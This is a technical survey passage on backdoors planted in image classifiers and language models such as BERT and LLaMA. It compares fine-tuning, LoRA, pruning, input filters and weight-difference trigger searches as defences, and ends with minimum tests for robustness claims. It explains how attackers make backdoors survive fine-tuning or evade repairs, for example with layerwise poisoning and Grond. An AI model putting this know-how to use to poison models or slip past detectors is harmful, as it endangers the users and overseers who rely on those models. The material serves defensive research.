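If a test trigger stops working, that is weaker evidence, because a backdoor added in a short round of fine-tuning may be easier to remove than one added during the original training.

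The clearest sign that fine-tuning has changed the model too little is that the weights have moved no further than they would in ordinary fine-tuning. FT-SAM should also have reduced the largest filter norms, and D3 should have rotated the selected layers without changing their norms. As with masking, unchanged clean accuracy alone does not show that the repair worked.

Changing the model too much lowers its accuracy on the test images. If accuracy falls there but stays close to 100% on the fine-tuning images, the model has overfitted, and the defender needs more clean images, fewer passes or fewer trainable layers. If accuracy falls on both sets, the constraint is too strong. For example, the weight penalty at γ = 0.05 reduced average clean accuracy to 39%.

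## Fine-tuning a language model whose weights may be poisoned

Most people who adapt a language model take weights that someone else trained and fine-tune them on their own task. They often have tens of thousands of clean examples, whereas most repairs of image models use a few hundred or a few thousand images. Backdoors can still survive, partly because fine-tuning changes a language model's weights very little.

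A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, called its embedding. A stack of layers then processes the embeddings. BERT, the model used in much of this research, has 12 layers in its standard version. To classify film reviews, for example, the user adds a small classifier on top of BERT and trains the two together.

### Why the backdoor survives

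Kurita and colleagues poisoned BERT so that, even after a user fine-tuned it, a few rare, meaningless tokens would make it output the attacker's chosen label. On SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, the attack succeeded 100% of the time. Clean accuracy was 92.3%, compared with 92.9% for a model fine-tuned from unpoisoned weights. The attack also worked well on toxic comment detection. It was weaker on spam detection, where long emails contain many other clues. There it succeeded 58% of the time in a model that still filtered spam well.

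A rare trigger doesn't appear in the user's data, so its embedding gets no gradient from the task. Fine-tuning can still damage the backdoor by changing the layers that process the embedding. For one small step of gradient descent, the effect is approximately

change in backdoor loss = −η · (b · t)

where η is the learning rate, b the gradient of the loss on triggered inputs with the attacker's label, and t the gradient of the user's task loss. If the two gradients are perpendicular, b · t is zero and the step leaves the backdoor as it was. The backdoor weakens only when b · t is negative, which means that the user's task happens to pull against it. Kurita and colleagues trained their poisoned weights to avoid this conflict, using either the user's dataset or a similar public one.

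Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning also depends on which layers it is in. Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, observed that fine-tuning BERT mainly changes the upper layers. They planted a backdoor that began in the lower layers. After fine-tuning, those layers still reacted strongly to the trigger, and the reaction had faded only in the top few layers.

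More fine-tuning doesn't necessarily weaken a backdoor. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) studied a backdoor in open language models that lets the attacker extract the user's private fine-tuning data. The extracted text matched the private data more closely as the user increased training from one pass over the data to ten. The study's explanation is that the trigger instruction is very different from the user's instructions, so training on the user's instructions hardly affects the model's response to the trigger.

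### Learning rates and weight decay

Kurita and colleagues tested how changes to the user's fine-tuning settings affected their SST-2 backdoor. By default, they used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.00002, batches of 32 and three passes through the data.

| Change to the settings | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92.3% |
| Weight decay of 0.00001 | 100% | 91.3% |
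| Plain gradient descent instead of Adam | 100% | 91.4% |
| Batches of 8 | 99.7% | 91.4% |
| Learning rate of 0.00005 | 65.0% | 90.1% |

The weight decay in this test was too weak to show whether weight decay can work. SST-2 has about 67,000 training sentences, so three passes take about 6,300 steps. If the optimiser shrinks the weights in a separate step, as AdamW does, a weight that the data don't support loses about a millionth of its size over the whole run. With a more typical λ of 0.01, it loses about 0.1%. Halving the weight would take a λ of about 5.5, which would also push the weights the model learned before fine-tuning strongly towards zero. The moderate penalties that weakened backdoors in image models can't simply be copied to a language model, because its learning rate is hundreds of times smaller.

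The higher learning rate weakened the backdoor, and Kurita and colleagues suggested fine-tuning close to the rate at which training fails. But this defence is unreliable. When they combined the higher rate with batches of 8, their strongest attack still succeeded 50–63% of the time on SST-2 and 82–100% on toxic comments. On spam, training already failed at rates above 0.00002, so they could not raise the rate.

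Li and colleagues found that older backdoors began to fade at a learning rate of 0.00005 and succeeded less than half the time at 0.00007. At 0.0001, two of these older attacks succeeded 12% and 18% of the time on SST-2, not far above the 8.9% error rate of an unpoisoned model, while the backdoor in the lower layers succeeded 56.5% of the time. That backdoor lasted until the learning rate was too high for the model to learn the task properly.

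### Pulling towards received or trusted weights

Users often want to preserve what a model learned before fine-tuning. One way is the L2-SP penalty, which pulls every weight w towards its received value w₀:

(λ/2) · Σ (w − w₀)²

This can protect a backdoor too. Suppose the clean task would be best served by a weight of w*, and that its loss rises by (h/2)(w − w*)² as the weight moves away. The total loss is then smallest at

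w = (h · w* + λ · w₀) / (h + λ)

A weight that serves the trigger might have a received value of 5, while the clean data weakly favour zero, with h = 0.01. Without a penalty, long enough training brings the weight to zero. With an L2-SP penalty of strength λ = 0.1, it settles at about 4.5, so the backdoor keeps most of its strength. Ordinary weight decay has the opposite effect because it pulls the weight towards zero, as the clean data do. If the clean data have no effect on the weight, h is zero and L2-SP holds it at 5.

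Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to each weight with a separate strength, λFᵢ, where Fᵢ measures how much the model's answers depend on that weight, as in natural gradient fine-tuning. The effect on a backdoor depends on the data used to calculate Fᵢ. On clean examples, a weight that matters only when the trigger is present has an Fᵢ near zero, so the penalty leaves it free to change but does nothing to remove it. If the examples contain the trigger, Fᵢ can be large, and the penalty then protects the backdoor.

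These results are calculations from simple models, not measurements on a poisoned language model, but they suggest that the reference weights should come from a source the defender trusts.

*Fine-mixing* (Zhang et al., 2022) mixes the weights of a BERT that someone else fine-tuned, and may have poisoned, with those of a clean copy of the original BERT, then fine-tunes the result on a small clean dataset. Fine-tuning the clean BERT alone would avoid the backdoor, but with only 64 sentences it reaches about 70–80% accuracy, compared with 92–96% with the full sentiment datasets. Mixing preserves part of what the received model learned from more data. In tests on sentiment classification, neither ordinary fine-tuning nor Fine-Pruning could remove the backdoors with as little loss of accuracy as Fine-mixing.

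Mixing doesn't help if the attacker poisoned the original pre-trained model and no clean copy exists. If the defender has a clean copy and plenty of data, fine-tuning that copy is simpler.

### Adapters on a poisoned base

Large models are expensive to fine-tune in full, so many users train a LoRA adapter instead. For a weight matrix W, the adapted model uses

W + s · BA

where B and A are two narrow matrices and s is a scale. Training changes only B and A. If W has 1,024 rows and columns, it has about a million weights, while a common size of adapter has 16,384. W stays exactly as the attacker left it, so the backdoor can only stop working if the adapter's output outweighs or cancels its effect.

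Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on poisoned versions of BERT, RoBERTa (a later relative of BERT) and LLaMA (a larger model that generates text). They also built a defence that inspects the inputs instead of changing the weights:

1. Copy the received model and fine-tune the copy on clean text with random labels, using a small set of added parameters.
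2. Run each new input through the copy. It should be unsure about ordinary text, with a confidence near 50% if there are two classes, but still be confident when it meets the trigger.
3. Reject inputs for which the confidence exceeds a threshold, such as 70%. Pass the others to the user's fine-tuned model.

The table shows attack success on SST-2 when the attacker planted the backdoor using a different dataset of film reviews. The triggers were a rare word, a fixed sentence or a particular sentence structure.

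| Model and trigger | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | LoRA with the input filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, rare word | 77.6% | 99.7% | 7.9% |
| BERT, sentence | 68.2% | 100% | 17.8% |
| BERT, structure | 67.9% | 79.3% | 33.0% |
| RoBERTa, rare word | 13.8% | 99.7% | 0% |
| RoBERTa, sentence | 9.4% | 87.1% | 0.1% |
| RoBERTa, structure | 58.5% | 71.1% | 7.4% |
| LLaMA, rare word | 33.7% | 100% | 0% |
| LLaMA, sentence | 14.2% | 100% | 0% |
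| LLaMA, structure | 47.2% | 70.9% | 29.0% |

LoRA left every backdoor stronger than full fine-tuning did, but full fine-tuning was also far from reliable at removing them. The filter was worst at catching triggers based on sentence structure, perhaps because similar structures also occur in ordinary text. When the attacker had used SST-2 itself to plant the backdoor, the structural trigger got past the filter in 55% of cases on LLaMA with LoRA. The filter can also reject clean text. On BERT with the sentence trigger, it lowered LoRA's clean accuracy from 92.5% to 86.3%.

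An input filter also has to run for as long as the model is in use, since the backdoor stays in the weights. Its advantage is that the defender doesn't need to know which weights cause the backdoor.

### A weight penalty for adapters

Recent tests of weight penalties against backdoors in language models seem scarce. In one, *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) argue that an adapter fails mainly because its effect is too weak and points in the wrong directions, and less because of the number of weights it can train.

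Their calculation treats the model as a single linear layer and compares the spectral norm of the received weights, σ(W), with the adapter's, σ(BA). Luong and Chen conclude that the backdoor fails when the scale s exceeds

s* = (p / q) · σ(W) / σ(BA)

Here p is the backdoor's push towards the target label, as a share of the largest push W could produce. The adapter's push towards the correct label is at least a share q of its own maximum, after subtracting the most that the trigger could take away. With p = 0.3, q = 0.6, σ(W) = 10 and σ(BA) = 0.5, s would have to exceed 10, whereas users commonly set it to 1 or 2. (The published assumption says only that the backdoor is at least as strong as p, but the conclusion needs p to be its exact strength or an upper limit.)

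In BERT and RoBERTa, σ(BA) was indeed far smaller than σ(W). Raising s after training eventually stopped a backdoor in LLaMA, but at s = 128 it also reduced clean accuracy. Luong and Chen's method, RoRA, therefore changes the training as well. During fine-tuning, it randomly switches off 10% of the received weights' contribution, so the adapter has to learn more of the clean task itself. It adds the penalty

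λ · (‖UᵀB‖² + ‖AV‖²)

where the columns of U and V are directions in which W acts. The penalty discourages the adapter from strengthening directions that the received model already uses, which may include the trigger's. After training, RoRA scales the adapter up until its spectral norm equals that of W.

The penalty pushes the fine-tuned model away from the received model, unlike L2-SP, which pulls it closer. For the penalty to work as intended, U and V should contain only W's strongest directions. If W is square and U and V contain all of its directions, the penalty is ordinary weight decay on A and B, and the later scaling would undo much of the shrinkage.

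The table gives attack success on SST-2.

| Model and trigger | LoRA | Switching off weights only | Penalty only | Complete method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, rare word | 99.7% | 10.3% | 13.4% | 6.5% |
| RoBERTa, sentence | 87.1% | 65.7% | 93.8% | 17.1% |
| LLaMA, rare word | 100% | 23.0% | 77.5% | 2.3% |
| LLaMA, sentence | 100% | 12.8% | 98.4% | 11.9% |

The penalty alone worked well in only one of the four cases and did little or nothing against the sentence trigger. Switching off part of the received weights usually helped more. The complete method kept clean accuracy within about two percentage points of LoRA's on this dataset.

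Results were worse on CoLA, where the task is to judge whether sentences are grammatical. RoRA left the sentence trigger working 60% of the time in BERT and 75% in RoBERTa. Full fine-tuning left attack success at 98% or more for every model and trigger tested, possibly because CoLA is much smaller than SST-2 and the weights had less time to change.

Luong and Chen's SST-2 figures for full fine-tuning and LoRA are identical, to two decimal places, to those of Zhao and colleagues for all six combinations of model and trigger that both studies used. The figures probably come from the earlier study, so RoRA may have started from different poisoned models than the two methods it is compared with. That difference would not easily explain such large gains, but it makes their exact size uncertain.

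A user who doesn't know the trigger could find it difficult to choose how much of the received weights' contribution to switch off. Switching off only 5% left attack success in LLaMA at 54%, while switching off 30% lowered clean accuracy to 88.6%. A user who checked only clean accuracy would have no reason to prefer 10% to 5%.

### Outlying weights that healthy models need

Defences that shrink outlying weights have another problem in language models, because a healthy model can depend on a few of its outliers. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that removing a single weight can destroy a model's ability to generate text. Perplexity, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, rose by three orders of magnitude, and accuracy on tasks presented without examples fell to the level of guessing. Apple's summary, *The "Super Weight"*,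 includes an example in which Llama-7B, which has about seven billion weights, completes a sentence sensibly before the removal and produces gibberish afterwards.

Larger parts of a model can also be indispensable. Some language models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of many small networks, called experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) found a very small number of experts whose removal significantly worsened the output, especially in mathematical reasoning.

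A defender can't distinguish a super weight from part of a backdoor by size alone, and could remove a super weight by setting every outlying weight to zero. Penalising outliers during fine-tuning is also risky, especially with an exponential penalty, which can ruin a trained model that already has extreme outliers.

Masking is safer if the defender learns the masks on clean text, because removing a super weight raises the clean loss enormously, so the optimisation would keep its mask close to 1. A defender can also find these weights before the repair, using a method from Yu and colleagues that needs no data, and exempt them from the penalty. Adapters often avoid the problem. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) notes that its LoRA set-up never changes super weights directly, only the inputs that reach them. However, LoRA therefore also leaves any malicious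 outliers in place.

Removing inactive parts of a model can also leave the backdoor in place. In *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense* (2026), Fine-Pruning only reduced the success rate of a patch attack from 98.2% to 71.3% on a model that processes images and text. The paper's own defence applies penalties to the model's internal features and outputs, not to its weights.

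### Looking for the trigger in the change to the weights

A defender who has a trusted copy of the base model can subtract its weights from those of the suspect model. This leaves only the changes, so natural outliers that fine-tuning did not alter disappear. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, a preprint by the independent researcher Snigdha Khilar, uses these changes to look for the trigger itself.

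*Fine-mixing* had already included a simpler check of this kind, which compares how far each word's embedding has moved, adjusted for how common the word is. Khilar reports that trigger words scored about 0.44 and ordinary words below 0.1. The check finds nothing if the attacker leaves the embeddings unchanged, so Khilar kept the embeddings fixed and examined the layers instead.

For each token, let x be the input it typically produces at a layer of the trusted model, and ΔW the change to one of that layer's matrices. The size of ΔW · x shows how much fine-tuning changed the layer's response to that token. This score is misleading on its own, because some tokens score highly after any fine-tuning. In two unrelated clean models, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore fine-tuned at least five clean models from the same base and calculated, for each token,

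z = (score − mean score in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models

For example, a token that scores 4.0 when clean models average 3.9, with a standard deviation of 0.2, has a z of only 0.5. A token that scores 2.0 when clean models average 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1, has a z of 5 and is much more suspicious. The method doesn't need to run the suspect model. It takes each token's highest z across a set of early layers and reports the word or word fragment that ranks first.

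The backdoors made small models agree with a user's wrong answer whenever the prompt began with a two-word phrase. In all 14 ordinary backdoors in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, which have about 360 million weights each, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. The ranking also worked for all six backdoors in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar reports these separately because that model had learned the underlying task poorly.

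The method still worked in 12 of 14 cases when the attacker avoided changing the earliest layers. It failed in all 16 cases when the attacker kept the backdoor out of the scanned layers and disguised those layers with harmless-looking changes. It also failed in both designs tested when the attacker trained the model to keep the trigger's score low, which left attack success at 100% and clean accuracy unchanged.

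Khilar also tried three rules for choosing which layers to scan. The first checked whether a layer had changed at all, and the other two compared the size of each layer's change with a threshold. Simple attacks broke the first two. Khilar reports in the preprint's abstract that all three failed, but in the detailed results the third withstood every strength of one kind of disguise, though by a margin of only 4%. Khilar expects a more persistent attacker to break it, and like the other two, it failed in the 16 cases where the backdoor lay outside the scanned layers. The final method scans a fixed set of layers and skips those with no change, so an attacker has less control over which layers are scanned.

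These results come from one synthetic task and models of at most half a billion weights. Larger models may be harder. Khilar cites a different detector that perfectly separated poisoned adapters from clean ones in a model of 1.5 billion weights but did only modestly better than chance in one of 7 billion.

Even when the method found the trigger, restoring all the weights it examined to their trusted values left attack success at 97%. Further tests suggested that the backdoor was spread redundantly over early layers, and Khilar had to restore between 7 and 15 whole layers to stop it. An unusual change can therefore reveal a backdoor without being necessary for it to work, so shrinking only the most suspicious weights may leave the backdoor intact.

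One pass of clean fine-tuning left attack success at 99%. Editing the early layers so that they no longer responded to the recovered token lowered it to 14% on average across 17 models. In a separate comparison on six models, the edit left attack success at 10%, while deleting the token from every prompt left it at 5% and reduced clean accuracy less.

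## Testing the defence against different and informed attackers

Testing a defence against only one attack can make it look more effective than it is, because the defence may remove one backdoor and leave a similar one almost intact. Xu and Koffas applied channel Lipschitz pruning, which sets filters with unusually large weights to zero, to two CIFAR-10 classifiers with backdoors triggered by a pattern blended over the image. Attack success fell to 0.5% in one classifier but stayed at 99.6% in the other, where the attacker had also given some poisoned images their correct labels and varied the trigger during training.

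Most published tests are too narrow to reveal such a gap. Abad and colleagues found that researchers typically test a defence against one to five attacks, and that the newest of the five most popular attacks dates from 2021. Only about 58% of the defences they reviewed were tested against an attacker who adapts to the defence.

### Choosing the test attacks

A good set of test attacks varies both what the attacker changes and what the attacker controls. Testing against ten patch attacks reveals little more than testing against one, so Abad and colleagues recommend using diverse attacks rather than many similar ones.

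The test should include both visible and faint triggers. Faint triggers can be easier for a weight-based defence to handle than visible ones, because a small change to the image tends to need larger weights. The test should also include attacks that leave the poisoned images correctly labelled. On CIFAR-100, the defences that best suppressed one such attack, Narcissus, did so by cutting clean accuracy to below 10%.

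The set should also cover attackers who control only the data, those who run the training, and those who edit finished weights, because the defender's options differ in each case.

Results on one dataset or network often don't carry over to another, and sometimes the attack doesn't either. Tajalli and colleagues planted a warping backdoor that succeeded 98.5% of the time in a ResNet-18 but only 22% of the time in a small vision transformer. Of their 76 backdoored ResNet-18 models, 15 had an attack success rate below 60% before anyone tried to repair them, and removing a backdoor that barely works is weak evidence that a defence is effective.

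Chance also affects the results. Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times, using a patch backdoor in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half of them.

### Twelve attacks against three repairs

The comparison by Xu and Koffas covers most of these differences. They trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10, usually with 5% of the images poisoned, and ran each repair at its default settings. The table shows channel Lipschitz pruning and two repairs that used a clean set of 1% of the training data: adversarial neuron pruning, which masks filters, and FT-SAM, which fine-tunes the weights. The last column gives results for the 200-class subset of ImageNet, where they tried only eight of the attacks. All figures are attack success rates after the repair.

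| Attack | Attacker controls | Channel Lipschitz pruning | Adversarial neuron pruning | FT-SAM | FT-SAM, ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | Data | 49% | 1% | 3% | 2% |
| Blend (blended pattern) | Data | 1% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| AdvDoor (faint optimised pattern) | Data | 6% | 29% | 1% | 99% |
| LC (correct labels) | Data | 0% | 24% | 2% | – |
| Narcissus (optimised pattern, correct labels) | Data | 98% | 49% | 24% | 83% |
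| Adap-blend (blended pattern, some correct labels) | Data | 100% | 68% | 22% | – |
| WaNet (slight warping) | Training | 2% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| IAD (trigger varies by image) | Training | 1% | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| BppAttack (reduced colour depth) | Training | 2% | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| SSDT (works only on chosen classes) | Training | 1% | 1% | 1% | 76% |
| DFST (complex internal features) | Training | 4% | 4% | 0% | – |
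| DFBA (edited weights) | Weights | 10% | 10% | 5% | – |

On CIFAR-10, FT-SAM reduced the success rate of all twelve attacks to 24% or less. The average was 5%, compared with 16% for adversarial neuron pruning and 23% for channel Lipschitz pruning. All three repairs lowered clean accuracy by about two percentage points on average, so FT-SAM's advantage didn't come from giving up more accuracy.

The ImageNet results are much worse. Three of the eight attacks still succeeded at least 76% of the time after FT-SAM, and six of the eight succeeded more than 60% of the time after channel Lipschitz pruning. The ImageNet comparison did not include adversarial neuron pruning.

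The cause of the difference is unclear because several things changed at once. The ImageNet models used InceptionNeXt, a newer convolutional network, instead of ResNet-18. FT-SAM's default schedule also cut clean accuracy to 46.5%, so Xu and Koffas shortened it to 25 passes. They consider this harmless because their CIFAR-10 repairs usually converged within 20, but that is weak evidence about a different network and larger images. A longer but gentler repair might have removed more of the backdoor. The SSDT figure is also rough because it probably comes from a single class with 50 test images, in which case 76% means 38 images.

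Results on German road signs, again with ResNet-18, were in between. After FT-SAM, Narcissus still succeeded 55% of the time and AdvDoor 32%, while the other six attacks tested on this dataset each succeeded less than 1% of the time.

On CIFAR-10, the defences worked better against attackers with more control. The six attacks that need only the data succeeded 42% of the time on average after channel Lipschitz pruning, 29% after adversarial neuron pruning and 9% after FT-SAM. The six that need control of the training or the weights averaged 3%, 3% and 2%. Most of those attackers used their control to hide the trigger in the image or in the network's internal responses. Xu and Koffas suspect that such slight triggers depend on a few prominent features.

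Ordinary weight decay does little by itself to stop backdoors. Xu and Koffas trained the backdoored CIFAR-10 models with a common weight decay value, 0.0005, and each of the six data-poisoning attacks still succeeded more than 99% of the time before any repair.

### An attacker who expects the repair

Xu and Koffas built the Grond attack to withstand weight-based repairs. Unlike the other twelve attacks, it keeps the backdoor from concentrating in a few filters. The attacker must control the data, the training and the weights. The table gives Grond's success rate on CIFAR-10.

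| Training images poisoned | No repair | Channel Lipschitz pruning | Adversarial neuron pruning | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98.0% | 87.9% | 94.0% | 80.1% |
| 1% | 93.5% | 87.6% | 91.5% | 79.2% |
| 0.5% | 92.9% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 76.9% |

The received models had a clean accuracy of 93.4% to 94.4%, much like the other backdoored models, so a user would have no reason to suspect them. After FT-SAM, the attack still succeeded 72% of the time on road signs and 95% on the ImageNet subset.

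Pruning defences would probably have failed against Grond even with a better way of finding suspect filters. Xu and Koffas also removed the filters that responded most strongly to the trigger, which requires knowing the trigger. This eliminated the backdoor and kept clean accuracy high for ten of the other attacks, but it lowered clean accuracy for Grond, because Grond's backdoor relied on filters that were hard to separate from those needed for the ordinary task.

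The attack doesn't work equally well on every architecture, though. FT-SAM reduced its success rate to 24% or less on DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, but left it at 71% on EfficientNet-B0 and at 78% or more on VGG-16. On a small InceptionNeXt, the success rate fell to 2% for one version of the attack but was still 90% for another.

Tajalli and colleagues, including two of Grond's developers, later tested the attack on more datasets. Without any repair, it succeeded 93% of the time on CIFAR-10, 76% on Tiny ImageNet, 60% on Imagenette and 59% on CIFAR-100. With 0.3% of the images poisoned, it succeeded only 2% of the time on Imagenette, while an ordinary patch attack at the same poisoning rate succeeded 87% of the time. Hiding a backdoor in the weights can therefore make it less reliable.

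Evading the defence can also leave a different trace. The highest channel bound in the Grond models was below the clean model's on three of the four datasets. A defender with several comparable clean models might notice that the weights are suspiciously even. However, the difference disappeared on Tiny ImageNet, and a harmless model trained with a strong weight penalty could look the same. Tajalli and colleagues argue more generally that an attack can evade a defence and still leave a trace.

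### Does evasion make the defence pointless?

These results suggest that outlying weights reveal only careless attackers. The evidence is strongest for models received from an untrusted supplier. Grond's developers had full control of the training, as such a supplier would, and their backdoor survived every pruning and fine-tuning repair they tried on ResNet-18. Adding Grond's precaution against outlying weights to other attacks also raised their success after adversarial neuron pruning, although the gain was small for the warping attack and two others with faint triggers. Grond's code is public, so later attackers can reuse it. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, warns that scans of the weights can miss very small or widely distributed changes. It recommends such scans only as one layer of a defence that also checks the data, the network's internal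 responses and the running model.

The opposing view is that a defence is still useful if it makes attacks more expensive or less reliable. Two other studies of informed attackers give it some support:

- *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* tested its detector, which examines final-layer weights, against two informed attackers, with 240 backdoored models each. One penalised unusual final-layer weights during training, and the other kept the final layer of a clean model unchanged. The second attacker lost more clean accuracy and attack success than the first, and the detector still caught some of the models.
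- In *Plato's Form* (2026), the attacker strengthened a language model's backdoor in advance so that it would outlast a repair that suppresses suspect components. Strengthening it by half cut clean accuracy on an emotion-classification task to 48.3%, compared with 91.0% for a clean model, and doubling it made the model's text incoherent. The attacker had to settle for an increase of 20%.

A defender can't assume that evasion will ruin the attack. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, one way of hiding from the trigger search destroyed the backdoor in four of eight models, but another had no downside for the attacker. The downside also seems modest for Grond on CIFAR-10, where its models remained accurate and the attack usually worked.

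Attackers who control only the data can't change the loss or adjust the weights after training, so they can't use Grond as its developers built it. The claim that a weight-based defence stops these attackers is plausible for small images but doubtful for larger ones. On CIFAR-10, FT-SAM held all six data-only attacks to a success rate of 24% or less. On the ImageNet subset, however, AdvDoor and Narcissus, which also need only the data, both succeeded more than 80% of the time after FT-SAM.

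These experiments also tested repairs to finished models, whereas a victim who trains on poisoned data could apply a penalty throughout training. The penalty might work better because it acts before the backdoor has formed, but it might work worse against an attacker who expects it and picks a trigger the network can learn without outlying weights. The comparison by Xu and Koffas doesn't settle this.

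An informed attacker who controls only the data can fail. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes a training method that diverts whatever the network learns fastest, which usually includes the backdoor, into a separate branch. The attacker optimised the trigger so that the network would learn the backdoor more slowly. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the attack succeeded 99.99% of the time without the defence and 0% with it. This result shows the advantage of controlling the training, but it doesn't show that looking for outliers helps, because the method doesn't penalise weights.

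### Attacks after the repair

Newer studies have also made the tests more demanding. Older tests often measure attack success only with the exact trigger used to plant the backdoor, so a low success rate can't rule out other triggers with the same effect. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) points out that a repair can break the link between one patch and the target class and still leave the model open to such triggers.

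Another test is how easily an attacker can restore the backdoor after a repair. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* repaired LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, and then fine-tuned it on 10 to 500 poisoned examples. After Fine-Pruning or channel Lipschitz pruning, 50 examples restored a high attack success rate. The rate rose much more slowly after the study's own repair, which removes suspect directions from the weights. Fine-tuning a model that never had a backdoor on the same examples would be a useful control, because 50 examples might be enough to plant a new one.

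Whether a repair prevents a backdoor from being reactivated can depend on the original attack. In tests on vision transformers, *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that an existing repair called PAM prevented reactivation of patch and warping backdoors but not of Narcissus and two others. The study's own method was the only one that still worked when the attacker had adapted to the defences.

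Some newer repairs have done well against attackers who know how they work. *GARD* (2026) protects models that learn to match images with text. It was tested against one informed attacker who simulated the repair while planting the backdoor, and another who weakened the signals that guide the repair. These attacks succeeded 97.0% to 99.8% of the time before the repair, and the study reports that the repair effectively mitigated them. However, the defence's developers designed both attacks, and developers have less incentive than outsiders to break their own method.

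### Minimum tests for a claim of robustness

A developer who claims that a weight-based defence is robust should have done at least the following:

1. Test a visible trigger, a faint trigger, an attack with correct labels, an attacker who controls the training and a direct edit of the weights. Use at least two poisoning rates, such as 0.5% and 5%.
2. Confirm that each backdoor works before applying the defence, and leave out or report separately any that succeed less than about 60% of the time.
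3. Use at least two datasets and two families of network. One dataset should have larger images and many classes, since results on CIFAR-10 can be misleading.
4. Fix the settings by a rule that doesn't use attack success, and apply the same rule to every attack.
5. Run the defence on clean twins, and report clean accuracy for these as well as for the backdoored models.
6. Repeat the main experiments with several random seeds and report the spread, especially for attack success.
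7. Test an informed attacker with the access that the claim allows. For a repair of downloaded models, this means someone who controls the training and the weights, and Grond is a reasonable starting point. For a penalty during training, it means someone who controls only the data but knows the penalty and its strength.
8. After the defence, try variants of the trigger and a small amount of new poisoned data, with a clean twin as the control.
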